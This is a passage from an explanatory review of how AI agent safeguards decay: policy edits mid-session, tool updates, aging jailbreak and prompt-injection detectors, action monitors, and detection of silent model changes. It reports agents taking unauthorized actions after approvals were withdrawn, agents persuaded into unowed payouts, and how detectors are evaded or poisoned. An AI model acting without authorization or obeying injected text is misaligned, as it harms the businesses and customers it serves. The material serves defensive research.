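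| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |

(Fable's totals are smaller because its provider refused some of the requests.)

Many of the failures without a signal were unavoidable because nothing the agent could read would have revealed that an approval had been withdrawn. In 14 of the 36 runs, however, the agent could have found the change with its ordinary reading tools, yet GPT-5.6 Sol still acted without authorization in 8 of them and Sonnet 5.5 in 9. The status tool helped only agents that used it, and GPT-5.6 Sol checked it after the change in 34 runs, compared with 12 for Sonnet 5.5. Notices worked well for the strongest models, but 12 of Qwen's 15 failures occurred because it sent the final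 request together with the preparation step, before any notice could arrive.

Santos-Grueiro also ran the tasks with a service that checked the approval at the time of each write, and no unauthorized change went through. The design guarantees this result, because the service and the grader applied the same rule. The agents' behavior after a refusal is more informative. In 42 runs an authorized way forward still existed, and the models found it in 9 to 30 of them.

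Old rules may persist partly because of the agent's own history. In *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026), models' final answers usually stayed close to their previous ones, whether or not the earlier conversation was good. In a maze experiment in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026), the quality of the first 4 steps affected the next 60. Agents in *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) kept trying commands that had stopped working, 0.9 to 3.7 times per task depending on the model.

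Starting a new session clears the history but does not remove old policies from the document store. *Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026) tested support agents for a fictional airline with over 10,000 internal documents. The airline's policies changed between customers' requests. Agents that searched the original documents did 11 to 13 points worse on requests under changed rules than on those under entirely new rules. The gap was 3 to 7 points when another model condensed the policies and rewrote the condensed version after each change, which removed many outdated rules. Each combination of model and design ran only once, but the difference suggests that a shop should remove an old policy from the agent's reach when it adds the new one.

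### Cutting the refund limit from 200 to 100 dollars

Suppose the refund agent's limit is 200 dollars, and a customer asks for 150 dollars back on a faulty coffee machine. The agent looks up the order and promises a full refund. Before it sends the payment call, a manager lowers the limit to 100.

If the limit is only in the prompt, the outcome depends on when the harness reads the edited text. If the harness loaded the prompt at the start of the session, the model still has the old sentence, so the agent follows its instructions and refunds 150 dollars. If the harness inserts the new sentence at once, the model's input contains both the limit of 100 dollars and the model's own promise of 150. Santos-Grueiro's results suggest that a strong model would probably stop and a weak one might well pay. If the agent has already sent the call, the edit comes too late to affect it.

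With an external check, the harness compares the amount with the current limit when the call arrives. Since 150 is more than 100, it blocks the call or refers it to a person, whatever text the model has read. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) describes a system that stores its rules outside the agents, so an operator can change a rule without editing any prompt. The effects of the edit are also easier to review than those of changing a sentence in a prompt, which nobody can list completely. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026) proposes running stored cases through the old and new rules and listing those that are newly allowed, denied or in need of review. For the refund limit, the list would contain only the unapproved refunds above 100 and up to 200 dollars.

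The check must read the current limit, because a copy saved at the start of the session would be as out of date as the old prompt. The limit could change again in the short gap between the check and the payment, so Santos-Grueiro proposes that the payment service verify the authorization in the same indivisible operation that moves the money. The check must also confirm that all the evidence applies to the same policy. Otherwise, it might accept a supervisor's approval of a refund under the old policy alongside proof that the new policy is in force, even though nobody approved the refund under the new policy.

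Blocking also has a drawback, because it can stop authorized actions. In *Deny Without Disabling* (2026), agents reread the current policy and a gate then checked the policy version. No wrong action got through in 240 trials, but only 83 of the 120 authorized actions did. One way to reduce this problem is to cancel only what depends on the changed rule. *Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps each approval and each fact as a separate record with a version number. If a flight costs 120 dollars and the customer's cap is 100, the system asks the customer to revise the cap and leaves a fellow passenger's booking unchanged. A refund system built this way could keep the order lookup and withdraw only the authority to pay 150 dollars.

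The direction of the edit also matters. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) proposes that lowering a ceiling should take effect immediately, while raising one should first require two signatures. This suits the refund limit because a mistaken cut delays some customers' refunds, while a mistaken increase pays out money the shop may not get back.

### Contracts written partly in the prompt

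An operator cannot move every condition into an exact check, because some, such as politeness or "refund only if the customer's reason is convincing", need judgment. These parts of the contract remain in the prompt or in policy documents, where they are much weaker. In a refund scenario in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), all three agent designs retrieved the policy in 30 of 30 runs but recorded the service credit it required in only 14 to 20.

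Customers can also persuade an agent to break a rule it has. In the airline tests, none of the agents paid a 500-dollar credit when a message contained a crude fake system command. But when ineligible customers politely asked for an exception, about nine in ten agents made payouts that the airline did not owe, even with the correct rule available. Devanathan and colleagues found that the few refusals came mostly from agents that had to work through a checklist of preconditions first.

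Meyer's scheme relied on a contract being separate from the routine it describes, so a programmer could reword the contract without changing what the routine does. Writing part of a contract into the prompt also removes that separation, because rewording a rule changes the agent's input and may change its behaviour on other matters. A shop that tightens the refund limit in its agent's prompt should therefore test the new limit and check that the agent still looks up orders and treats customers well.

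A rule that appears in both the prompt and the harness's check can end up with two different values. If the manager lowers the limit only in the check, the agent keeps promising customers 150 dollars and the harness blocks the payments. If the manager lowers it only in the prompt, the agent may usually follow the new limit, but the check won't stop it from paying 150 dollars to a persuasive customer. The shop can avoid both errors by storing the limit once, generating the prompt's sentence and the check from that record, and notifying sessions in progress when the limit changes.

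## What changes when the tools are updated?

A shop can control its agent's prompt and refund limit, but other companies often run the payment service and the order database that the agent calls. When those companies update a tool, they can change what the agent reads, which calls succeed, and what a successful call does. The table shows the main kinds of change, using the refund agent as an example.

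| Change | Example | Effect if the agent carries on as before |
|---|---|---|
| Added tool | The payment service offers a store-credit tool next to its refund tool | The agent may choose the wrong tool and get no error |
| Renamed or merged tool | The refund tool becomes one option of a general payment tool | Calls to the old name return an error |
| Withdrawn tool | The order lookup disappears | Calls return an error |
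| Altered parameters | The refund tool starts to require a reason code | Calls without the code return an error |
| Rewritten description | The refund tool's description now recommends a fraud check first | Old calls still work, but the agent may plan differently |
| Moved endpoint | The server's name leads to a different network address | Nothing visible, if the new host answers in the same way |
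| Changed behaviour, same definition | The refund tool starts adding the delivery charge to every amount | Calls succeed, and customers receive more than the agent intended |

The last row describes semantic drift of a tool, but the other changes can also weaken a contract. Suppose the harness applies the 200-dollar limit to every call to the refund tool. Once that tool is merged into the general payment tool, the limit no longer applies to refunds. If the harness allows only tools on an approved list, it will block the new refund calls, so customers will wait for their money but the shop won't overpay.

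### A census of the public registry

MCP has a public registry where clients can find a server by name. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) covers all 21,643 servers listed there in August 2026. Of these, 8,900 had more than one published version, which gave 37,160 transitions from one version to the next. Kraishan compared the description, software packages and network addresses before and after each transition, and sorted the differences into three classes.

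Of the 8,900 servers, 51 percent had a change of some kind. Silent semantic changes, which keep the identifiers the same but alter the meaning or destination, affected 41 percent. Additive changes, which offer a new package or address alongside the old one, affected 21 percent. Breaking changes, which withdraw a package or address, affected 16 percent.

The 41 percent probably overstates how often the meaning changed. Kraishan counted every rewritten description as a silent semantic change, even if the owner had only corrected a spelling mistake, and 36 percent of servers had a rewritten description. The 370 servers (4 percent) that moved to a different host under the same name are a clearer concern. Most of these moves were probably routine, but neither the registry nor an installed client can tell a routine move from a hostile takeover.

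None of the registry's 72,606 version records contains a tool definition, so the census could not show how often the tools had changed. An operator who wants to compare an approved definition with the current one must keep a copy or fingerprint of the approved one. The approval can also become outdated quickly, because at least half of the servers that changed did so on the day they first appeared. However, the median server in the registry had only one GitHub star, so the figures may not describe the tools that large companies rely on.

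### What happened to the tools themselves

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied tool definitions directly in *MCPEvol-Bench*. They began by testing 1,869 servers on the hosting platform Smithery every week. The share that worked fell from 72.7 percent in the first week to 52.0 percent in the twelfth. The researchers attribute the drop to compatibility problems during updates, but the error codes they cite could also come from abandoned projects.

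A study of 9,273 published versions of 515 servers found that, by the latest version, owners had modified 32.5 percent of the initial tools and removed another 22.1 percent, for a total of 54.6 percent. The most common changes in these published packages were rewritten tool descriptions and new tools, while hosted servers more often had parameter changes.

Many old versions no longer ran, so the researchers simulated updates for their benchmark. They had Claude Opus 4.5 rewrite the code of 123 servers with 1,272 tools. In each round, the model applied one of 11 mutation operators, which are instructions for a particular kind of edit:

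- Four operators change the set of tools. They add a tool, replace one, remove one and move its essential functions elsewhere, or add one and revise the descriptions of related tools.
- Four change parameters. They add optional ones, alter their types or constraints, remove redundant ones, or revise the parameters and the tool's description together.
- Three change only the text, by rewriting a tool's description, its parameters' descriptions, or both.

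The edits were supposed to preserve what the tools could already do, and another model generated tests to check this. Twelve models then attempted 201 tasks with the original servers, again after three rounds of edits, and again after five. A language model scored how well each agent had fulfilled the task, from 1 to 10.

| Model | Original | Three rounds | Five rounds | Change, original to five |
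|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.74 | 6.24 | −13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.61 | 6.18 | −14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.93 | 6.77 | −5.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | 6.40 | 6.13 | 5.72 | −10.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.28 | 5.94 | 5.32 | −15.3% |
| o3 | 5.79 | 5.23 | 5.07 | −12.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.73 | 5.20 | 4.96 | −13.4% |
| GPT-4o | 5.24 | 5.03 | 4.43 | −15.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5.05 | 5.19 | 5.16 | +2.2% |
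| Qwen 3.5-27B | 4.46 | 4.55 | 4.13 | −7.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.84 | 3.88 | 3.93 | +2.3% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.38 | 3.21 | 3.41 | +0.9% |

Nine of the 12 models scored lower after the tools were updated. Llama 3.3 and the smaller Qwen model did not, but their scores were low from the start. A high initial score did not guarantee stability. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 started with almost equal scores, but Sonnet's dropped nearly three times as much.

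For the three strongest models, adding a tool lowered the score by an average of 0.96 points, and rewriting a tool's description lowered it by 0.81. Removing a tool lowered it by only 0.13, and removing redundant parameters raised it slightly. These figures are rough because when a server had several kinds of edit, Liu and colleagues divided the change in score equally among those kinds.

The three models made about a third more errors in planning and in interpreting results, but malformed calls and poor tool choices did not increase significantly. A harness that checked only the format of each call would have missed most of the new errors.

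The comparison also has a problem, because the researchers wrote and tested the tasks on the original servers, so scores might have fallen somewhat after any change, even a harmless one. Their test with real updates also suggests this. On 86 tasks, the three strongest models scored 4 to 12 percent lower with older versions of the servers than with current ones. Liu and colleagues present this as confirmation that real updates cause the same trouble, but the newer versions gave better results. A simpler explanation is that agents do best with the version the tasks were designed for. This still matters to an operator who has adjusted an agent's prompt and tests to the tools in use at the time of approval.

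### The train-ticket case

One benchmark task involved a business trip from Beijing to Shanghai the following Wednesday. The agent had to find morning high-speed trains and add them to a travel plan. With the original tools, it searched directly for all trains between the two cities and received a perfect score.

The ticket tool's departure parameter accepted either a name or a station code. The update kept both options, but added an optional price filter and a note that another tool could look up the code. This time the agent looked up station codes and then searched only for trains between one station in Beijing (VNP) and one in Shanghai (SHH). It missed trains that used the cities' other stations, and its score fell to 5.

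The old search would still have worked. Every call the agent made was valid, and the ticket tool returned correct results for the search it was given, so there were no errors. A contract that checked each call separately would have passed the whole run. To catch the mistake, the contract would need a condition on the outcome, such as requiring the search to cover every station in both cities. This example illustrates how a description can redirect an agent, but it can't show how often that happens, because it is a single case and agents vary from run to run.

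### Added, merged and withdrawn tools

*Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy, 2026) tested changes to tools one at a time. The small model Qwen 3.5-9B was given 300 dialogues that each required one tool call. Adding outdated examples or marketing language to the description lowered accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and renaming or reordering parameters lowered it by 0.7. Both differences are small enough to be noise. Adding one decoy tool with a similar description lowered accuracy by 4.7 points, from 75.7 to 71.0 percent.

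This fits the drop in performance from added tools in MCPEvol-Bench, but seems to conflict with the larger drop from rewritten descriptions there. Task length may explain the difference. The train agent made only valid calls but planned the search badly, and a test of one call cannot measure planning.

New tools can also help. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Stay Still*, generated 200 versions of a simulated online shop by adding, reorganizing and withdrawing capabilities. After additions, success rose for three of five models and barely changed for the other two. But the tasks were new for each version and could use the added tools, whereas the decoy was never the right choice. A store-credit tool might help the refund agent if the shop's policy includes store credit, but otherwise it might cause mistakes.

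After tools were withdrawn, four of the five models did worse than in the original shop. GPT-5's success rate fell from 56 to 45 percent, while its average number of tool calls rose from 8.1 to 20.6 as it kept retrying tools that were no longer available. Giving agents a record of their work in an earlier version usually reduced the number of calls, but often lowered the success rate too, because some of the record was out of date.

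Merged tools can be especially hard for a small model that a company has trained on its own tools. In *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to do simulated household tasks with 13 tools. The models coped fairly well with renamed tools. The researchers then merged the 13 tools into 5, so that "go to the countertop" became an option of a general tool for handling furniture and containers. With a harness that gave only one-line descriptions, the environment rejected 81 percent of the larger model's calls as invalid, and the model's success rate fell by 48 points under one training method. The model often invented plausible tool names instead of using the ones it was given.

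The loss was 17 points when the harness, both during and after training, gave fuller descriptions, a list of currently usable tools and a note of what the agent was carrying. The results come from small models in a simplified world, but companies use such models for repetitive work because they are cheap to run.

### Loud and silent failures

A failure is loud if the tool returns an error or the harness can detect that a call is invalid, and silent if the call succeeds but the result is wrong.

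Failures that a program can detect are often repairable. In the tests by Chattopadhyay and colleagues, changes to the tools caused 67 failures in cases that Qwen had previously handled correctly, 22 in the dialogues and 45 in a harder set of single requests. In 65 of them, the call was invalid or incomplete, so a program could detect the fault. The researchers sent the model a list of its errors and had it retry, which repaired 52 of the 67 failures without breaking any call that was already correct. Simply repeating the request helped much less. The method worked poorly with Llama 4 Scout, which often left out the tool's name. GPT-4o-mini had lost little accuracy when the tools changed. The researchers also warn that automatic repair could conceal an attack if the added tool is malicious.

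*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), also by Kraishan, compared how agents respond to both kinds of failure in 1,920 trials with six models. Agents treated an inserted fault as a problem in 91.3 percent of trials when the tool reported an error, but in only 58.8 percent when it returned a wrong value in the correct format. Even the lower figure overstates how well they detect these faults, because they also reported problems in 26.8 percent of trials without a fault. A prompt that asked agents to check after every call did not close the gap between loud and quiet failures.

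An agent that notices a fault cannot always finish the job. A missing tool was the only fault that clearly reduced recovery, which fell to 39.9 percent. For comparison, two runs without faults agreed 63.3 percent of the time. If the order lookup disappears, the refund agent may recognize the problem immediately and still be unable to help the customer.

The research covers obvious failures and visible changes to definitions much better than semantic drift. Kraishan could not observe how tools behaved in the census. Liu and colleagues and Chattopadhyay and colleagues deliberately kept the tools' existing functions intact, and Li and colleagues left changes in tool behaviour to future work. The inserted wrong values are the closest test of semantic drift, but they may be easier to notice than a consistent new rule, such as a delivery charge added to every refund. None of these studies shows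 how often real tools change their behaviour while their definitions stay the same.

### Repairs that pass their checks

Conventional software offers better evidence about silent changes. When an update breaks a program, engineers may ask a language model to repair it, and the repaired program can run without errors but produce wrong results. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Accepted but Wrong*, using 73 tasks based on 60 documented changes in Python, the JavaScript platform Node.js and the database SQLite. In one case, a newer version of Python's sum function was more accurate than the old one, so its totals no longer matched those stored in a ledger.

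For the main experiment, the researchers built possible repairs from documented pieces of code. They ran every combination on hidden inputs to find the wrong ones, then measured how many of those would pass a release check.

| Changes tested | Wrong repairs passed, typical inputs only | With one input based on the release note |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 41.0% | 6.5% |
| Changes that raise an error | 29.7% | 5.3% |
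| Silent changes | 57.1% | 8.0% |

The extra test input exercised the behaviour described in the release note. For example, if a payment service announced a new way of calculating tax on partial refunds, only a test with a partial refund could reveal a difference. Adding this input did not make the check reject more correct repairs. The researchers got the expected result by running the old program on the old software, so they did not need a model to judge what was right.

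In another experiment, models wrote whole programs. With the extra input, the share of wrong programs that passed fell from 51.7 to 11.4 percent for gpt-oss-20b, but only from 71.3 to 48.1 percent for GPT-5.6-luna. Only 23 of the 199 GPT-5.6-luna programs that ran cleanly were wrong, so that model's percentages are uncertain. Still, they suggest that a stronger model's mistakes may be harder to catch, even if it makes fewer.

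A model can also write the test inputs. In the main experiment, GPT-5.6-luna wrote three inputs without access to the program or the hidden inputs, and the share of wrong repairs that passed fell to 7.0 percent. When Chen and colleagues used the model to remove inputs for which the old result should no longer apply, the share rose to 15.7 percent because the model wrongly removed many of the inputs that revealed the change.

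The main study did not include web services, which many agents' tools depend on, but a small exploratory test covered six public tasks involving them. Three repairs passed the visible check but failed the full one. Each was supposed to log in again but reused an old access token that the simulated service happened to accept.

The method may also be hard to apply to a hosted tool, because the owner may have shut down the old version, leaving only saved responses for comparison. And if the owner changes the tool's behaviour without publishing a note, the operator cannot know which input to add.

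## What happens when attacks change but the safeguards do not?

A safeguard can weaken even when nobody has edited the model, the prompt or the tools, because its designers made assumptions about what attackers would try. Suppose the shop puts a detector, a small model that scores each customer's message, in front of its refund agent. The harness blocks messages that resemble the fraud attempts known in spring. By autumn, fraudsters have changed their wording, so the detector receives different text even though it scores any given text as it did before.

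Detectors mainly look for jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into material the model will read, such as an email or a web page. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection, because a language model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data. Attackers can also rephrase an attack in endless ways, so a list of forbidden phrases soon has gaps. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google researchers who found 32 percent more malicious injections in a web archive in February 2026 than in November 2025.

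### A detector followed for ten months

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, measured how a jailbreak detector's performance changes over time. Their dataset contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests, dated from February to December 2023. The harmless requests came from real conversations with a chatbot. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from a website where users posted prompts and voted on them. The researchers used 188 archived copies of the site to estimate each prompt's popularity on each day, then drew ten prompts a day, favouring those that were popular or gaining votes. Most of the other jailbreaks came from online forums, and the researchers checked those by hand.

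One detector was trained on the first month of data, with human labels, and left unchanged for the other nine. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2 to 5.5 percent.

They then tried a detector that updates itself. Each week, the current version labeled all the new prompts as jailbreaks or harmless requests. The researchers added these prompts to the training data, treated the labels as correct and trained the next version. After the first month, no person labeled any prompts. For comparison, they retrained a detector each week with human labels on every prompt, which they consider far too expensive in practice. The table shows the share of jailbreaks each detector missed over the whole period, at two settings for false alarms.

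| Updates after the first month | New human labels | Missed, with 1% of harmless requests flagged | Missed, with 0.1% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Weekly, with human labels | Every prompt | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Weekly, with the detector's own labels | None | 0.2% | 0.3% |

The detector's own labels worked as well as human ones because the jailbreaks changed slowly. A slightly altered jailbreak still resembled the old ones enough for the detector to label it correctly, and the next version of the detector could then learn the alteration.

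When the self-updating detector started with one week of human labels instead of a month, it missed 2.5 percent of jailbreaks at the 1 percent setting, slightly more than a detector that never changed. It also did poorly on two kinds of computer-generated jailbreak that were absent from the dataset. Among those that produced harmful answers, it caught only 10 percent of one kind and 14 percent of the other.

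A second method, active monitoring, caught 51 and 79 percent of them. It starts from harmful answers and tests whether the suspected jailbreak also makes a model answer other harmful requests, so it doesn't depend on the attack's wording. Because it works only after the model has answered, it can alert analysts to a new attack but runs too late to stop a refund.

A company under attack should probably expect higher error rates than these. The 3,000 jailbreaks from the voting site came from only 76 different prompts, so the detector processed many of those prompts repeatedly. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or adapt to it, and they studied chatbots, not agents with tools.

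### Detectors in 2026

Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, tested a detector that the security company Sangfor runs for its customers. They tested the version deployed on 30 March 2026 on six threats that appeared in live traffic by June. Three were new ways of disguising a harmful request, and three were kinds of harmful content that the detector had never learned. The researchers used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a detector misses harmful requests or flags harmless ones. The March version scored between 22 and 84. After six updates, the detector scored between 96 and 99.

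The March version failed in two ways. It caught only 43 percent of harmful requests about gambling. It caught 97 percent of harmful requests framed as role-play, but it also blocked 67 percent of harmless role-play requests. An outdated detector can therefore block honest customers as well as miss attacks.

Ming and colleagues chose threats that had already got past the detector, so these scores show how large a blind spot can be, not how much the detector declined overall. Standard benchmarks would not have revealed the problem, since the March version scored between 77 and 94 on six of them.

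Researchers can also simulate a detector's ageing by leaving some types of attack out of its training data. Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, trained a detector that scored 100 percent on test prompts of the same types as its training data, but 75.5 percent on a test that included three omitted types. Labelling every prompt an attack would have scored 66 percent on that test. Once someone knows which attacks a detector misses, repairing it can take few examples. Adding 24 examples of two omitted types raised accuracy on a related test from 66.7 to 96.5 percent.

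A detector's confidence may not show that it is missing attacks. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, fixed the alarm thresholds of three publicly released detectors and tested them on several kinds of attack. They missed between 1 and 97 percent of attacks, depending on the detector and the kind of attack. On average, they rated the attacks they missed as at least 99 percent likely to be harmless. An operator who sent only borderline messages to a human reviewer would have caught almost none of the missed attacks.

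### Learning from wrong labels

Confident mistakes are especially dangerous in a detector that learns from its own labels. If it labels a new kind of attack harmless with high confidence, the next version learns the mistake. Piet and colleagues did not find errors compounding this way in their data, but they attribute that to the slow pace of change.

An attacker who knows that a detector learns from traffic can also poison it by sending material meant to distort what it learns. *WAPP* (2026), a study of website firewalls that learn their rules from live traffic, assumes that attackers can target the training data and filters out untrusted traffic before learning. The attackers in the jailbreak dataset were not trying to poison a detector, so the good results on that dataset are little evidence about this risk.

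At Sangfor, staff begin each update by spending about two hours confirming a new threat and collecting at least 30 examples. Ming and colleagues say they keep this human confirmation because it makes the system hard to poison. Language models then generate about 4,000 harmful and harmless training examples, so customers' messages do not go straight into the training data. The whole update takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 by hand. Over two months the system handled 14 of 15 new threats, and staff took over the other one, which used a language with little training data.

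Two other precautions limit the damage from a bad update. Sangfor releases a new version only if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and loses no more than 5 points on any earlier one. It also trains each version from the original base model, so engineers can discard a bad version without passing its errors on to later versions. A shop with a self-updating detector could similarly test each version on a set of human-labelled messages that the detector never trains on.

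### Limits on what the agent can do

A limit on an agent's actions does not depend on how an attack is worded, so it does not have to keep up with new wording as a detector does. If the harness blocks every unapproved refund above 200 dollars, it blocks a 900-dollar refund whether the fraudster used an old trick or a new one. David C recommends putting more effort into such limits than into keeping malicious text away from the model.

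In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) compared the two approaches on 13 tasks with 12 tools. Their strictest limit was a task-bound monitor, a program designed to allow only the actions that the user's request authorizes. They ran a fixed set of attacks against two small real models, with 156 attempts for each pairing of model and defence. They also simulated a fully compromised model that always obeys the attacker and tries every attack in their collection.

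| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Attacks that succeeded, Qwen2.5-7B | Simulated compromised model, any unauthorized action | Simulated compromised model, severe action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| Warning in the prompt | 65% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| Marking untrusted text, plus a detector | 12% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Task-bound monitor | 1.3% | 7.7% | 23% | 0% |

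The case for action limits depends on attackers who adapt, because the detector did better than the monitor against fixed attacks on the larger real model. The evidence on adaptive attackers comes from a simulation. Aljumaily and colleagues assumed that text-based defences weaken with each attempt, and they acknowledge that the larger model's results contradict this. The result for the compromised model depends less on that assumption, because a warning cannot restrain a model that always obeys the attacker, but the monitor can still block its calls.

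The remaining 23 percent was harm within the limits, such as a false statement in a report the agent was allowed to write. These actions had low severity ratings, and harm averaged 0.69 out of 10 across all the compromised model's runs, including those where no attack succeeded. At the shop, a fraudster could similarly get 190 dollars for a kettle that was never broken, then do it again from another account. Each payment is within the limit, so the shop still needs a detector, a check on repeated claims or a person to review them.

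In the simulation, sending even minor actions to a human reviewer after the agent had read untrusted material cut the remaining harm by 62 percent. Without the monitor, however, the compromised model kept sending requests until the reviewer made a mistake. Capping approval requests per session limits this problem. The simulation assumed the reviewers' error rates, so the figures illustrate the mechanism and do not predict how real staff would perform.

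Action limits can also have gaps that attackers find later. Of 33 working variations of the attacks, a simple list of permitted tools would have let through 27, basic checks on the tools' inputs 18, stricter checks 6 and the task-bound monitor 1. *AGENTCAP* (2026), a system that authorizes each tool call, cannot compensate for a policy that allows too much or trusts the wrong source. An attacker could also replace a tool and abuse a call that the policy permits.

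Limits are usually quicker to repair than detectors. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that Google can tighten its fixed rules by changing a configuration, which is faster than retraining a model.

### Recording assumptions about attackers

Designers leave most of these assumptions unwritten, so nobody notices when one stops being true. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to estimate the risk of catastrophic harm from AI. One proposal was to record every assumption behind an estimate, along with its evidence and a level of confidence. Those maintaining the estimate could then see which assumptions a new attack or a more capable model puts in doubt.

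The workshop did not discuss runtime contracts, but the same kind of record would suit them. For the refund agent, it might include these entries:

| Assumption | Evidence | Confidence | Review when |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector misses under 1% of fraudulent messages | A test on hand-labelled messages from March | High for known tricks, low for new ones | Staff or another shop report a new trick |
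| Few people make repeated false claims under 200 dollars | Six months of refund records | Medium | Claims from linked accounts increase |
| Only staff can write in the order database | The database's access settings | High | A supplier or customer gains access |

The experts did not agree on how often to update risk estimates. They generally agreed that important new evidence should trigger an update, and that a fixed calendar alone would not be enough. A calendar can be too slow when attacks change quickly and wasteful when they don't. Sangfor met 15 new threats in two months, so a quarterly review would have left most of them open for weeks. In the jailbreak dataset, by contrast, a detector retrained monthly did as well in the final month as one retrained weekly, provided both had started with a full month of human labels. (The law may impose its own duties to reassess.)

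A program can provide some of the triggers. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, compared a detector's recent scores with a saved sample and raised an alarm when their distributions differed too much. This caught 87 percent of artificial changes in traffic without a false alarm in a matching unchanged stream. With a window of 100 scores, the alarm came an average of about 40 messages after the change. False alarms became over five times as common when ordinary traffic was more varied than the sample. The method can also miss new attacks that score like harmless messages, as in Biswas's tests, because they may barely change the distribution.

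*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's internal response to each attack instead of the detector's score. Its program raises an alarm when no known attack method explains a run of recent attacks. One version recognized 46 percent of new methods and another 65 percent, which means many new methods would trigger no review.

People are also more likely to report false alarms than missed attacks. A customer will complain if the harness blocks their refund, but a successful fraudster won't. This seems to affect how people maintain hand-written security rules. In Sigma, a public collection of rules for finding attacks in computer logs, *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories* (2026) found a median of 32 days between successive revisions that reduced false alarms, and 125 days between those that widened coverage. To find unreported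 fraud, the shop could have someone regularly review a random sample of refunds that passed every check.

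## How can an unannounced model change be detected?

A company that rents a model usually sees only the model name it requested and the text it received. It could send an old request again and compare the answers, but a language model can answer the same request differently without having changed. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026), 221 of 4,116 results (5.4 percent) differed when the same models received the same queries twice.

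Some of this variation is deliberate. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and the server draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. At zero, the server always takes the most likely one. Answers can vary even then, because servers process several customers' requests together and the size of the batch slightly affects rounding in the calculations. Successive requests may also go to different machines.

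Detection methods compare two collections of answers and calculate the p-value, which is how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. Testers commonly declare a change when the p-value is below 5 percent.

### Comparing samples of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared whole answers. The tester chooses about 25 prompts, such as unfinished Wikipedia paragraphs, and collects ten answers to each from a trusted source. This can be a copy of the model that the tester runs, or the same service at an earlier date. The tester then collects ten answers per prompt from the service under test. A program scores the similarity of two answers by counting the positions where their text matches, and computes

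distance = (average similarity among old answers) + (average similarity among new answers) − 2 × (average similarity between old and new answers)

If nothing has changed, an old answer resembles a new one about as much as it resembles another old one, so the distance is close to zero. To get a p-value, the program can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and count how often the shuffled groups are at least as far apart as the original ones.

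In simulations, the test detected alterations to a model at a median rate of 77 percent. The alterations included watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical pattern to the text, and quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save money. The test was much weaker at detecting the mildest quantization. It always detected a swap between unrelated models, but detected swaps between some closely related models in Meta's Llama family only about three-quarters of the time.

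In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, each a single model served by one company. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had released. Each audit cost less than a dollar, but hourly audits of one endpoint would cost about $146 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, according to a later study of a cheaper method.

### Tracking probabilities

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* by Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) reduced the yearly cost of detection to 14 cents. It uses the log probabilities that some providers return along with the text. These are the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to its most likely next tokens, and they contain much more information than the one token the server sampled.

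The tester sends the single letter "x", requests one token in reply and records the log probabilities. After several repetitions, a program averages the values for each token. It does the same at a later date and computes

S = average over all tokens of |old average − new average|

Shuffling the two sets of measurements again gives a p-value. One letter is enough because most ways of altering a model change all its weights, which shifts almost every output a little.

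Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange to measure how small a change each method could detect. It makes 58 altered copies of a model, ranging from almost identical to severely damaged. Some copies receive a little extra training (fine-tuning) on 1 to 512 conversations. Others have some weights deleted or random noise added. The score is the probability that a method rates an altered copy as more suspicious than an unaltered one, so guessing scores 0.5.

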